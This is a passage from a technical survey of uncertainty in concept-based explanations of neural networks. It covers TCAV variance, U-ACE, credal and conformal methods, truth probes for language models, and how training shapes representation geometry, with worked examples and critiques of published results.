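| α-TCAV, κ = 0.5 (matches five runs) | 0.78 | 0.62 |

The gap narrows but does not close. For an exactly neutral picture, more data doesn't close it either, because S(x) and τ(x) shrink together. With κ = 1, the vote is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 at every N, so one draw in ten falls below 0.05 or above 0.95. Its variance is 1/12, compared with 1/4 for the hard vote. Multiplying S(x) by the same constant at every N would make the vote settle at 0.5, but the vote would no longer be a probability that the derivative is positive.

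Schnoor and colleagues also dispute Wenkmann and Garreau's advice to split the examples among several runs. With fewer examples per run, each vector is noisier, which pulls the expected score towards 0.5. If the true derivative is two standard deviations above zero with the full set, a single vector gives a positive sign 98 percent of the time. Splitting the examples into five sets lowers this to 81 percent for each vector. Schnoor and colleagues recommend using all the examples for one vector and smoothing the vote. Under their normal model, with the covariance known, the matched version of α-TCAV has the same expected score as the split runs and never a higher variance. For a neutral input, its variance is about a third lower. Since Wenkmann and Garreau aimed only at low variance, this improves on their advice, provided the researcher can estimate the covariance well.

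The tests of these scores covered ten attributes and ten species from the CUB bird photographs, with 40, 160 or 400 examples and 250 redraws of each vector. Ordinary TCAV always varied the most, and the matched α-TCAV the least. Variance fell with more examples for every method, which suggests that few of these cases were exactly neutral. The ranking of concepts hardly changed, so smoothing mainly affects how certain the scores look.

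The same experiment also revealed an error that more examples don't remove. Some species have a given attribute far more often than others, so a vector trained on all the photographs partly points towards those species. Schnoor and colleagues built a second reference vector from comparisons within each species, and the share of positive derivatives often differed considerably between the two reference vectors. For some of the smoothed scores, the error against the second reference grew slightly with more examples, as the trained vector converged to the direction biased towards certain species.

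### Uncertain concepts and uncertain importance

TCAV tests one concept at a time and needs labelled examples of each. *Estimation of Concept Explanations Should be Uncertainty-Aware* (Piratla, Heo and colleagues, 2023) presents U-ACE, a method designed to rank hundreds of concepts without labels. U-ACE uses the image–text network CLIP to score how well each concept's name fits each image in a data set. It then estimates how strongly each concept contributes to a class logit in the network being explained.

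A concept's activation can be noisy for two reasons. The network's representation may contain no information about the concept, or the concept may be hard to see in the image. To measure the noise, let θ be the angle between CLIP's representation of the image and that of the concept's name. For each concept, the method also searches for the direction in the network's own representation space that best reproduces CLIP's scores over all the images. The cosine similarity between the two lists of scores defines a second angle, α. Piratla and colleagues expect the true activation to lie between cos(θ + α) and cos(θ − α), which gives:

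mean activation m = cos θ · cos α

spread s = sin θ · sin α

Suppose cos θ is 0.3. If the network reproduces CLIP's scores well (cos α = 0.95), the mean is 0.29 and the spread is 0.30. If it reproduces them badly (cos α = 0.2), the mean falls to 0.06 and the spread rises to 0.93.

Piratla and colleagues report that this spread worked well in tests of both kinds of noise. But the formula seems better suited to missing information than to a hidden object. For a given concept, α is the same for every image, and if cos θ varies between 0.2 and 0.3, sin θ varies only between 0.95 and 0.98, so the spread barely distinguishes a clear photograph from an obscure one. The method also needs many images, because with fewer images than activations, some direction will usually reproduce any list of scores exactly.

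U-ACE predicts the class logit as a weighted sum of the mean activations. Before seeing the logits, it gives the weight of concept k a normal prior centred on zero:

w_k ~ N(0, λ / ε_k²)

Here ε_k is the average spread of the concept's activation over the images, and λ is a constant that the method tunes to the data. If a concept is three times as noisy as another, the standard deviation of its prior is a third as large, so the data must support it more strongly before it gets a large weight. With M for the table of mean activations (one row per concept), Y for the logits and β for the precision of the fit, the posterior is also normal:

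covariance Σ = (β M Mᵀ + diag(ε²) / λ)⁻¹

mean = β Σ M Y

An ordinary linear fit has no such protection. Suppose one relevant concept has a weight of 1 and the estimated weights of irrelevant concepts scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 0.5. The relevant concept has the highest weight 79 percent of the time against ten irrelevant ones, but only 32 percent of the time against fifty. An ordinary fit can also go wrong when no concept on the list is relevant. Suppose two concepts are identical except that one overlaps with the relevant direction by 2 percent and the other by 1 percent. The fit can then reproduce the logit exactly by giving them weights of 99 and −98. Piratla and colleagues show that their prior keeps both weights near zero.

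They then explained a scene-recognition network using 730 concepts and two image collections, ADE20K and PASCAL. They compared their method with TCAV and with two linear fits, O-CBM and Y-CBM, which are based on CLIP but lack the uncertainty terms. O-CBM first maps CLIP's text descriptions into the network's representation space, while Y-CBM uses CLIP's concept scores directly. The reference was a linear fit to human concept labels. In the table, a concept's importance is its rank divided by the number of concepts, and smaller differences are better.

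| Average difference in importance | TCAV | O-CBM | Y-CBM | U-ACE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| From the human-label reference, ADE20K | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| From the human-label reference, PASCAL | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| Between ADE20K and PASCAL | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.19 |

U-ACE came closest to the reference on both collections and changed least between them. But the reference changed by 0.41, as much as TCAV did, so it is an unreliable standard. Also, a method that shrinks doubtful weights to zero will look stable whether or not it is right. A separate test used features that people had identified as misleading, such as a door in pictures of doormats. U-ACE ranked the known misleading feature in its top ten of 2,020 candidate words for 25 of 40 classes, compared with 22 for Y-CBM and 14 for O-CBM. Piratla and colleagues did not measure how many of the other words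 in those lists were wrong.

U-ACE ranks concepts by the posterior mean divided by the standard deviation. This score can therefore be near zero both for a concept that the network clearly doesn't use and for one for which the images provide little evidence, although only the first is known to be unimportant. A user would need the mean and the standard deviation separately to tell them apart. The method also treats CLIP's scores as correct and has no term for concepts that CLIP can't recognize.

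### When a flat boundary is the wrong shape

All of these calculations describe uncertainty about the direction of a flat boundary, but the boundary may not be flat. Suppose a network places tigers and zebras at opposite corners of a square, with lions and cows at the other two corners. A straight line can separate any one animal from the rest, but no straight line can separate the striped animals from the plain ones. More examples would make the CAV more stable but no better at separating the two groups.

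Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, replace the vector with a region. They assume only that inputs close together in a crowded part of the space nearly always agree on the concept. With a function k that is high for nearby points and low for distant ones, they define the concept density at a representation a:

ρ(a) = average of k(a, positive example) − average of k(a, negative example)

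The region where the density ρ is positive can be curved or in several pieces. In practice, it is fitted with a support vector classifier that uses the same kernel k and needs to keep only some of the examples. A density near zero can mean either that positive and negative examples balance or that there are no examples nearby. A Gaussian process probe distinguishes these two cases.

They trained classifiers on 200 positive and 200 negative examples per concept, for networks that recognize handwritten digits, abnormal heartbeats and bird species. The regions were substantially more accurate than linear classifiers on new examples, especially in the deeper layers. For each class, they calculated a TCAR score, the share of the class's examples that fell inside the concept's region, and compared it with the share that people had labelled with the concept. The correlations were 1.00 for digits,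 0.99 for heartbeats and 0.86 for birds, compared with 0.60, 0.74 and 0.52 for TCAV scores.

The second comparison is unfair to TCAV because the human labels record how often a concept is present. The TCAR score measures this too, whereas TCAV measures whether the prediction responds to the concept.

High accuracy also doesn't show that the network represents a concept as a category. Crabbé and van der Schaar chose concepts that follow from the class, such as "contains a loop" for digits. If a network has gathered each digit into its own cluster, a flexible classifier can learn any grouping of digits, including an arbitrary one such as 1, 4 and 8. Repeating the test with arbitrary groupings would show how much of the advantage comes from flexibility alone.

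### Vectors from the edge

Walker (2024), in *Concept Boundary Vectors*, computes a single vector from the examples nearest the boundary between two concepts. The method finds pairs of representations, one from each concept, that are close together. It computes a vector of length 1 between the members of each pair, then looks for the vector most similar to all of these. Walker assumes that a flat boundary can separate the two concepts and that each concept is uniform enough for one direction to describe it.

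In a small network trained on handwritten digits, with each digit as a concept, moving a representation along a boundary vector nearly always raised the target digit's logit more than moving it along a CAV, and it lowered the original digit's logit more. Both kinds of vector had less effect where the boundary was more complicated. Walker also checked whether the vector from digit 1 to 2 plus the vector from 2 to 3 came closest to the vector from 1 to 3. This held more often for boundary vectors than for CAVs, but it is weak evidence that the vectors capture meaning, because differences of means add up this way whatever the concepts are.

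Walker did not measure how much boundary vectors vary with the examples. They probably vary more than a difference of means does, because they depend on a few pairs at the edge, and one mislabelled example there could add several misleading arrows. In a larger image model, the number of pairs shrank in later layers, and Walker acknowledges the risk of overfitting. But in the digit network, the vectors also worked on representations far from the edge.

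### A distribution over concept vectors

For language models, Zhao and colleagues model the variation between probes as a distribution, which they call a Gaussian concept subspace. Each of their 1,000 resampled probes for a concept gives a vector. They calculate the mean and variance of every coordinate and treat the coordinates as independent. They then sample new vectors within one standard deviation of the mean to represent the concept.

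Zhao and colleagues tested this on two Llama 2 models and Gemma-7B with 16 concepts, such as "bird" and "town", in four broader categories. GPT-4o wrote 5,000 positive and 5,000 negative texts for each concept, and every probe used a random 1,000 of each. They report that the sampled vectors resembled the original ones and that relations between concepts matched the expected categories. Sampled vectors worked better than a single probe or a difference of means when added to a model's activations to make film reviews more joyful, and the text stayed fluent.

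The paper motivates the distribution by suggesting that a concept has many facets, which one vector can't capture, but the distribution measures how much a vector changes when the texts change. If the 1/N rule holds for these probes, the distribution would shrink towards a single point as each probe received more texts, however many facets the concept has. The sampled vectors may also steer better simply because they contain less noise than any single probe. If the limit of one standard deviation applies to each coordinate, they keep only about 29 percent of the original variance, so each is close to the average of 1,000 probes.

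## Intervals and label sets in place of a single probability

A thousand resampled probes give a thousand probabilities for the same input, and averaging them discards information about their spread. A researcher can instead report a range of probabilities, known as a credal interval, or list the labels that remain plausible given the evidence. Conformal prediction produces such lists and guarantees that they contain the right label at least a chosen fraction of the time, on average. This guarantee assumes that the calibration examples and new inputs are exchangeable (for example, drawn independently from the same distribution), an assumption that easily fails for probes.

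### Credal intervals

A credal interval for a concept contains every probability that an analyst considers compatible with the evidence. Unlike a posterior distribution, it doesn't rank the values inside it.

The judge labeled two of the three narrow vessels without a handle as cups. An analyst who doesn't want to commit to one prior can fix only the prior's weight, here equal to two imaginary drawings. The estimated rate is 2/5 if neither imaginary drawing is a cup and 4/5 if both are, so the credal interval runs from 0.40 to 0.80. The table compares it with an ordinary 95 percent confidence interval.

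| Drawings | Cups | Credal interval | Confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 2 | 0.40 to 0.80 | 0.09 to 0.99 |
| 300 | 200 | 0.66 to 0.67 | 0.61 to 0.72 |

A confidence interval comes from a procedure that captures the true rate in at least 95 percent of repeated samples, but a credal interval has no such guarantee. After 300 drawings, the choice of prior hardly matters, so the credal interval is less than one percentage point wide, yet the true rate could easily lie outside it.

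A credal interval also differs from the lower and upper approximations of a rough set, which are two sets of objects rather than two numbers for one object. Someone who knew only the approximations could still assign a drawing the interval [1, 1] if it is in the lower approximation, [0, 0] if it is outside the upper one, and [0, 1] if it is in the boundary region.

An interval can change the decision. With the earlier losses of 10 for an error and 4 for a deferral, accepting the narrow vessels without a handle was the best choice at a probability of 2/3. But the interval includes probabilities as low as 0.40, where accepting has an expected loss of 6, so a cautious analyst who compares worst cases would defer. After 300 drawings, the worst-case expected loss of accepting is 3.4, and the same analyst would accept.

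### Five heads on one encoder

*Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (Mukherjee, Bailleux et al., 2026) applies credal intervals to concept bottleneck models for text. Its method, CREDENCE, uses a language model with frozen weights to represent each text. Five small classifiers, called heads, each predict every concept from that representation. The heads differ in size and in some training details so that they don't all learn the same function.

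The lowest and highest of the five predictions form the credal interval for a concept, and their variance across all five measures epistemic uncertainty. A separate output, trained to predict annotators' disagreement about the concept, estimates aleatoric uncertainty. A linear classifier computes the final label from the average of the heads' predictions.

To carry the intervals through to the label, take the low end of each interval that has a positive weight and the high end of each that has a negative weight. This gives the lowest possible logit, and the opposite choice gives the highest. As an invented example, suppose that the logit for "positive review" is 2 × (good service) − 1 × (noisy) − 0.7, and that the heads predict:

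| Head | Good service | Noisy | Logit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Average | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.21 |

lowest logit = 2 × 0.55 − 0.60 − 0.7 = −0.20

highest logit = 2 × 0.80 − 0.30 − 0.7 = 0.60

The probability of a positive review therefore lies between 0.45 and 0.65, which leaves the label open.

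Mukherjee and colleagues prove that these bounds are exact when each concept can take any value in its interval independently of the others. In the example, the concepts are not independent, because the heads that predict better service also predict more noise. All five heads lead to "positive", with probabilities between 0.52 and 0.57. Passing each head's predictions through the classifier separately would preserve this agreement, but combining the intervals loses it.

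The published results depend little on the intervals, because the model classifies with the average and the experiments test the variance and the separate aleatoric output.

### How well the two signals work

The main test used CEBaB, a set of restaurant reviews. Annotators had judged the food, service, ambiance and noise in each review, and could answer "unknown". Mukherjee and colleagues measured how closely epistemic uncertainty correlated with the model's errors, and aleatoric uncertainty with disagreement between annotators. The table gives these rank correlations for CREDENCE with DistilBERT, the smallest language model they tried, and for the best of eight other methods in each column. The other methods included ensembles and the probabilistic concept bottleneck model.

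| Data set | Errors, best other method | Errors, CREDENCE | Disagreement, best other method | Disagreement, CREDENCE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CEBaB (restaurant reviews) | 0.201 | 0.251 | 0.356 | 0.742 |
| HateXplain (toxic posts) | 0.195 | 0.234 | 0.271 | 0.412 |
| GoEmotions (emotions) | 0.056 | 0.089 | 0.118 | 0.183 |

With DeBERTa, a larger language model, the correlations on CEBaB rose to 0.302 and 0.785.

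The correlations with errors are modest. DistilBERT got 68 percent of the CEBaB labels right. At that accuracy, a correlation of 0.251 means a wrong prediction has higher epistemic uncertainty than a right one about 66 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. The next best method, an ensemble of five complete models, reached about 63 percent.

The correlation with disagreement is much higher, but the comparison is uneven because only CREDENCE learned from annotators' "unknown" answers. Mukherjee and colleagues also tested versions of their model without this training, using the language model RoBERTa:

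| Training for the aleatoric output | Correlation with disagreement |
| --- | --- |
| None (disagreement between heads used instead) | 0.356 |
| Entropy, without annotators' answers | 0.412 |
| Predicted variance, without annotators' answers | 0.523 |
| Annotators' "unknown" answers | 0.785 |

Without the extra output, the correlation matches that of the best other method. Learning to predict the variance of the errors accounts for some of the gain, and the annotators' answers account for most of it. A plain concept bottleneck model with the same extra output might do just as well. The experiment does support Mukherjee and colleagues' narrower conclusion that a model needs examples of human doubt to predict it well.

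"Unknown" answers may not measure disagreement at all. If a review never mentions noise, every annotator can answer "unknown" and agree completely. The share of "unknown" answers was 25 percent for food and 76 percent for noise, as we would expect if reviewers write about food more often. Reviews with high aleatoric uncertainty were also short, averaging 4.2 words, compared with 12.1 for the others. The output may largely detect when a review omits a topic. That would be useful, but it differs from recognizing a remark that people interpret differently.

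### Separate parameters and separate signals

Mukherjee and colleagues argue that the two kinds of uncertainty can't collapse into one because they come from different parameters. But two outputs with separate parameters will give nearly identical signals if trained on the same target. Although the targets differ here, both signals depend on the same frozen representation, and both could rise for short reviews or unusual words.

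The evidence for some separation comes from the experiments. Using more heads strengthened the correlation with errors and left the correlation with disagreement unchanged. Removing the aleatoric output had the opposite effect. The two signals also divided the CEBaB reviews into groups with different accuracies:

| | Low aleatoric | High aleatoric |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low epistemic | 78.8% | 85.7% |
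| High epistemic | 56.6% | 65.3% |

Accuracy is more than 20 points lower in both columns when epistemic uncertainty is high, but slightly higher when aleatoric uncertainty is high. The two signals are therefore not interchangeable on this data set. They could be strongly correlated on a data set where the ambiguous texts are also the ones the model has rarely seen.

In a further experiment, correcting the five concepts with the highest aleatoric uncertainty raised accuracy on CEBaB by 18.7 percentage points, compared with 6.4 for the five with the highest epistemic uncertainty. But CEBaB has only four concepts, so correcting five should fix all of them under either ranking. The selection must have worked differently from its description, which makes the difference in accuracy gains hard to interpret.

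### What the spread of five heads can cover

The range from the lowest to the highest of five heads' predictions is not a reliable confidence interval, because the heads share an encoder and a training set. If each head were independently as likely to be too high as too low, all five would err in the same direction in one case out of sixteen, and the range would contain the true probability about 94 percent of the time. But if the shared encoder fails to record sarcasm, all five heads can misjudge a sarcastic review in the same direction, and the range will be narrow and exclude the true probability.

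The width also depends on how many heads the researcher trains. If the predictions were random draws from one normal distribution, their range would grow with the number of draws at a known rate. The last column applies that rate to the width reported for five heads.

| Heads | Average width reported | Width expected from random draws |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0.078 | 0.082 |
| 5 | 0.112 | 0.112 |
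| 10 | 0.156 | 0.148 |
| 20 | 0.195 | 0.180 |

As heads are added, the intervals widen about as fast as the range of a set of random draws would. Going from five heads to twenty makes the average interval 74 percent wider, although the evidence about each review is the same. The meaning of a width of 0.1 therefore depends on the number of heads, much as the size of a boundary region depended on the analyst's bins. Within one model, reviews can still be ranked by width.

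### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction determines how many labels to include from a desired success rate. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) traces the theory to decades of work by Vladimir Vovk and collaborators. In the simplest version, a researcher trains a classifier and then sets a threshold using labelled examples held out from training.

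Suppose a classifier gives each vessel a probability of being a cup, a bowl or a vase, and we want the label set to contain the right label at least 80 percent of the time. We take nine labelled vessels for calibration. For each one, we calculate a strangeness score, which is 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label. Sorted from lowest to highest, the scores are:

0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.55, 0.65, 0.90

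Suppose a tenth vessel is exchangeable with the other nine, meaning that all orders of the ten vessels are equally probable. Its strangeness score is then equally likely to have any rank from first to tenth, so the chance that it is at most 0.65, the eighth-lowest calibration score, is at least 8 in 10. We therefore include every label whose score would be at most 0.65, which means every label with a probability of at least 0.35.

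| New vessel | Cup | Bowl | Vase | Label set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.04 | Cup |
| B | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 | Cup, bowl |
| C | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.33 | Empty |

With n calibration examples and a permitted error rate α, the threshold is the score at rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. The guarantee relies only on the ranks of the scores, so it holds for any classifier. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes the method as making no assumptions about the model and minimal ones about the data. If the classifier is poor, though, its label sets will often be too large to be useful.

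A single label means only one candidate passed the threshold, and several labels mean the classifier could not separate them at the chosen error rate. An empty set is harder to interpret. Vessel C got one because the classifier divided its probability evenly, and it may be an ordinary vessel halfway between all three categories, even though researchers often take an empty set as a sign that the input is unlike anything in the calibration data. An empty set is also always wrong if one of the three labels is right, so it counts toward the permitted 20 percent of errors.

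None of these outcomes identifies the kind of uncertainty. Vessel B might be a genuine borderline case, or the classifier might have been trained on too few bowls.

The guarantee also holds only on average over all cases. If 90 percent of vessels are easy and their sets are right 98 percent of the time, the overall rate can be 90 percent even when the sets for the remaining vessels are right only 18 percent of the time. Inputs near a concept boundary are probably among the hard ones. A guarantee for each kind of input would be better, but *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* cites proofs that this is impossible for arbitrary continuous data.

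### Statements that are neither true nor false

A truth probe classifies statements as true or false, but a language model has no information about some statements. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, tested whether conformal prediction could make such a probe abstain on them. They used 16 language models with about 3 to 15 billion parameters and three data sets, on city locations, medicine uses and word meanings. Each data set contained true statements, false statements and statements about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". A program assembled the invented names from common letter sequences, and the researchers removed any they found to exist.

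One of the probes used the difference of means between true and false statements. The researchers set its threshold for 90 percent coverage, calibrating only on statements that were true or false. An invented statement should then have received an empty set, which they counted as "neither". For the chat version of the model Gemma-2-9B, the probe labelled the city statements as follows:

| Actual status | Labelled true | Labelled false | Flagged as neither |
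| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True | 89% | 9% | 2% |
| False | 5% | 93% | 2% |
| Neither | 79% | 19% | 2% |

The guarantee held for the statements it covered, since about 91 percent of the true and false ones got the right label. But the probe flagged invented statements no more often than ordinary ones, and the label it gave them seems to depend arbitrarily on the model. For the base version of Gemma-2-9B, the probe called 66 percent of the invented city statements false and 7 percent true, and flagged the other 27 percent.

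The formula for strangeness explains much of this. Let s be a statement's distance from the probe's boundary, positive on the true side and negative on the false side. The strangeness is e^(−s) for the label "true" and e^s for the label "false". Suppose calibration allows "true" when s is at least 0.4 and "false" when s is at most −0.4. A statement then gets an empty set only if s lies between these values. A statement at s = 9 may be further out than anything in the calibration data and still get a confident "true". The method can therefore detect invented statements only if they happen to fall close to the boundary.

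Calibration also assumes that the probe is always applied to the same part of a statement. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad trained and calibrated this probe on the last token, then took its highest score across all tokens. For Llama-3-8B, the probe then classified every city statement as true. Tokens such as "the" and "city" come before the sentence contains a claim, so they are not exchangeable with final tokens.

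### Adding a third label

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's remedy is to make "neither" a label of its own. They train three linear probes, one each to separate true, false and "neither" statements from the rest, and convert the three scores into probabilities that add up to 1. To find the informative tokens, their training procedure, sAwMIL, fits a first classifier to whole statements, uses it to pick the highest-scoring tokens in the part that completes the claim (such as "Latvia" in "The city of Riga is in Latvia"), and trains the final probe on those. Conformal prediction then uses all three labels, and the calibration data include examples of each.

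The table gives results for this probe, averaged over the 16 models and without abstentions. The measure is the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect classification and about 0 for guessing.

| Trained on | Tested on cities | Tested on medicines | Tested on words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cities | 0.96 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Medicines | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Words | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.87 |

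When trained and tested on the same data set, the two-label probe with conformal prediction scored between 0.60 and 0.80 for cities, depending on the language model, and between 0.36 and 0.42 for words. The third label seems to matter more than the conformal step. A simpler three-label classifier without conformal prediction did about as well as sAwMIL when both used only the last token, though it transferred less well to other data sets.

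Allowing the probe to abstain raised its average score on unfamiliar data sets from 0.63 to 0.82 when it was trained on cities, and from 0.81 to 0.86 when it was trained on words. The higher scores count only the statements that received a single label, so part of the improvement comes from leaving out the hard cases.

The third label's success may also depend on how the researchers made the statements. The same kind of program invented the names in all three data sets, so a probe could score well by detecting made-up words. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge that these statements only stand in for missing knowledge. Statements about real towns too small for the model to have learned about would be a harder test. A vague statement, such as "this vessel is a cup" when the vessel is halfway between a cup and a bowl, lacks a definite truth value for a different reason, so a probe trained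 on invented towns may not label it "neither".

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also found that the directions for "true" and "false" were not exact opposites, and concluded that truth and falsehood do not lie on one axis. This result is partly due to the third label. If the three kinds of statement sat at the corners of an equilateral triangle, the probes for "true" and "false" would point 120 degrees apart, yet a single axis would still separate true from false. The finding does show that "neither" statements don't simply lie midway between true and false ones, where they would have to be for the two-label probe to work.

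### Thresholds on unfamiliar tasks

The new cases can also differ from the calibration cases in their subject. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes to predict whether a language model had answered a question correctly, using seven data sets that covered general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and mathematics. In their main experiments, on Qwen 2.5 7B, the probe directions for different tasks were mostly far from parallel, with cosine similarities below 0.5. The directions for two sets of general-knowledge questions were more alike, with a similarity above 0.7. A probe trained on one task tended to work better on another when the two tasks' directions were more similar (a correlation of 0.59).

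When Azizian and colleagues forced the probes to use few activations, probes for different tasks also relied on mostly different ones, with less than 15 percent overlap in most pairs of tasks.

They then tested whether conformal prediction could keep a probe from accepting more than 30 percent of wrong answers as correct on a new task. They trained each probe on six tasks and tested it on the seventh, accepting an answer only if its score passed a calibrated threshold. They compared an ordinary threshold with the standard conformal one and with a variant designed for multiple tasks.

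| Threshold | Wrong answers accepted, mean | Wrong answers accepted, 80th percentile | Right answers accepted, mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 0.34 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Standard conformal | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| Multi-task conformal | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.24 |

The standard conformal threshold met the target on average, but a fifth of the results were at 0.47 or worse. A user with one new task cannot tell whether its result will be in that fifth. The multi-task variant kept the 80th percentile below 0.3, but it accepted only 24 percent of the right answers.

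Azizian and colleagues attribute this loss to the change of direction between tasks. The conformal guarantee requires exchangeable cases but not, as they say, a score that ranks answers reliably across subjects. It holds even for a random score, but then a threshold that accepts 30 percent of wrong answers will also accept only 30 percent of right ones. The changed direction therefore makes the old threshold unreliable, because scores on the new task have a different distribution, and also makes the scores less useful at any threshold.

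Some of the loss may come from the variant being too cautious. It accepted 9 percent of wrong answers when the target allowed 30 percent, so a lower threshold would have let through more right answers as well. The variant also has only six tasks from which to estimate how much tasks vary. The researchers split these into groups of 1,000 questions, which gave the method more groups but no new subjects.

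These results look less favourable than the transfer scores for sAwMIL, but the tasks were different. The sAwMIL statements about cities, medicines and words were all short claims that followed a few templates, and the researchers decided which were true. Azizian and colleagues tested a model's own answers, and what makes an answer wrong in arithmetic may have little in common with what makes one wrong in biology.

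A researcher could restore the guarantee for further answers of the same kind by recalibrating the threshold on a few dozen labelled answers from the new task. Recalibration would not align the probe with the new task's direction, however. If the probe's scores on that task are close to random, a threshold that accepts 30 percent of the wrong answers will reject about 70 percent of the right ones, and the researcher will need to train a new probe.

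## How training decides which inputs are alike

A new probe still has to work with the representation the encoder supplies. The methods described so far take that representation as given. Rough sets use its attributes, and Gaussian process probes use its distances or angles. A doctor who records a patient's temperature knows what the attribute means and how far apart 37 and 39 degrees are. By contrast, training sets a network's activations without anyone choosing what they mean or how far apart they are. It adjusts them until the outputs are right, and many arrangements of the same inputs lead to the same outputs.

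### One network on two scales

Suppose a unit in a network has an activation of 0.2 for a plain shirt, 0.5 for a faintly striped one and 0.9 for a boldly striped one. The faintly striped shirt is closer to the plain one. If each activation is replaced with its square root, the values become about 0.45, 0.71 and 0.95, and the faintly striped shirt is now closer to the boldly striped one. If the next layer first squares whatever it receives, it recovers the original activations exactly, so the two networks give the same output for every input even though they differ in which shirts are closer together.

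In the table, the judge has called only the bold shirt "striped", and the concept boundary lies at 0.7 on the original scale.

| | Original scale | After square roots |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Activations (plain, faint, bold) | 0.20, 0.50, 0.90 | 0.45, 0.71, 0.95 |
| Distance from faint to plain | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| Distance from faint to bold | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Distance from faint to the boundary | 0.20 | 0.13 |
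| Distance from bold to the boundary | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Boundary region, if shirts up to 0.25 apart are similar | Empty | Faint and bold |

The cosine kernel also reverses its ranking, though on the original scale its two values are nearly equal (0.965 for faint and plain, 0.964 for faint and bold).

Taking the square root of the activations doesn't change which inputs are exactly indiscernible, because two inputs have the same square root only if they have the same activation. Pawlak's equivalence classes therefore stay the same. Each shirt also stays on its own side of the boundary, but neighbourhoods, kernels and distances to the boundary change. Continuous activations hardly ever match exactly, so exact indiscernibility, the part of the theory that doesn't depend on the scale, gives an empty boundary region in almost every network.

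In many networks, rescaling a unit can change which inputs are closest together inside the network without changing the network's output. A ReLU, a common type of unit, passes on positive totals and replaces negative ones with zero. If we multiply its incoming weights and constant by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10, the network computes exactly the same function. Suppose shirt A differs from shirt B only in this unit, by 3, and from shirt C only in another unit, by 4. B is nearer to A before the change, but C is nearer afterwards, because the difference between A and B grows to 30 while the difference between A and C stays at 4.

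### Do the later layers settle the scale?

A trained network has only one set of later layers, and these work with the activations on their present scale. This suggests that we could better measure the distance between two inputs by how differently the later layers respond to them. Rescaling the activations leaves this measure unchanged, because the later layers change to compensate.

Distance measured at a later layer can differ from the straight-line distance that probes use, because the later layers may ignore one direction in the representation and amplify another, while straight-line distance counts both equally. The measure also depends on which later layer we choose. In a network that classifies birds by species, two images of the same species may produce almost the same final output, even if the bird's blue wing is visible in only one. An analyst interested in blue wings would have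 to choose an earlier layer, and the network doesn't determine which one.

Training can also favour one scale. Many training procedures penalize the sum of the squared weights. For a unit with one incoming and one outgoing weight, both equal to 1, the sum is 2. The tenfold change makes the weights 10 and 0.1 and raises the sum to 100.01, so the penalty favours the first scale. But the size of the weights has no obvious connection with whether people find two shirts alike.

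### Stretching near category edges

Learning to classify also changes distances in a more systematic way. People can more easily tell apart two speech sounds on opposite sides of the boundary between "b" and "p" than two equally different sounds on the same side. Psychologists call this categorical perception. *Category learning in deep neural networks* (Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal, 2025) derives a reason trained classifiers should behave similarly.

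Let x be an input's position on a path from one category to another, and let P(x) be the probability that an input there belongs to the second category. The first quantity they need is how sharply the category changes along the path:

F_cat(x) = P′(x)² / (P(x) · (1 − P(x)))

Here P′ is the slope of P. The second quantity, F_code(x), is how sharply the activations change, relative to the noise in them. Both are forms of Fisher information, a standard measure of sensitivity. No unbiased estimate of x from the activations can have a variance below 1/F_code(x). For a wide layer with little noise, Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal show that:

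information about the category in the activations ≈ information about the category in x − ½ · average of F_cat(x) / F_code(x)

Noise is most harmful where F_cat is high, so a network with limited sensitivity performs best when it concentrates that sensitivity there. Under one constraint on the information that the activations carry, the best F_code equals F_cat. Under other constraints the two are not equal, but the best F_code still increases with F_cat.

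If P(x) follows the same S-shaped logistic curve as a linear probe's score, F_cat is proportional to P(1 − P), which is 25 times higher at P = 0.5 than at P = 0.99. Because distance is proportional to the square root of Fisher information, when F_code equals F_cat, a small change in x at the boundary moves the representation five times as far as the same change at P = 0.99.

In an earlier paper, *Information theoretic study of the neural geometry induced by category learning* (2023), Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal tested the prediction on a small network for handwritten digits. They generated 31 images that changed gradually from a 4 into a 9 and calculated F_code for the last hidden layer. After training, F_code was highest around the point where the network's answer switched. *How does training shape the Riemannian geometry of neural network representations?* (2023) reports that training expanded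 the space along decision boundaries in simple two-dimensional tasks, and reports similar results for deeper networks trained on digits and everyday photographs.

The stretching doesn't mark the boundary exactly, even in theory. F_cat peaks at the boundary when both categories vary equally, but otherwise the peak can move towards the more variable one. For two equally common bell-shaped categories centred on −1 and 1, with standard deviations of 1 and 2, the boundary is at x = 0.24. F_cat peaks at about 0.81, where the wider category has a probability of 0.72. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal find that the shift is small when both categories are compact.

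### Language models at 10 and 100

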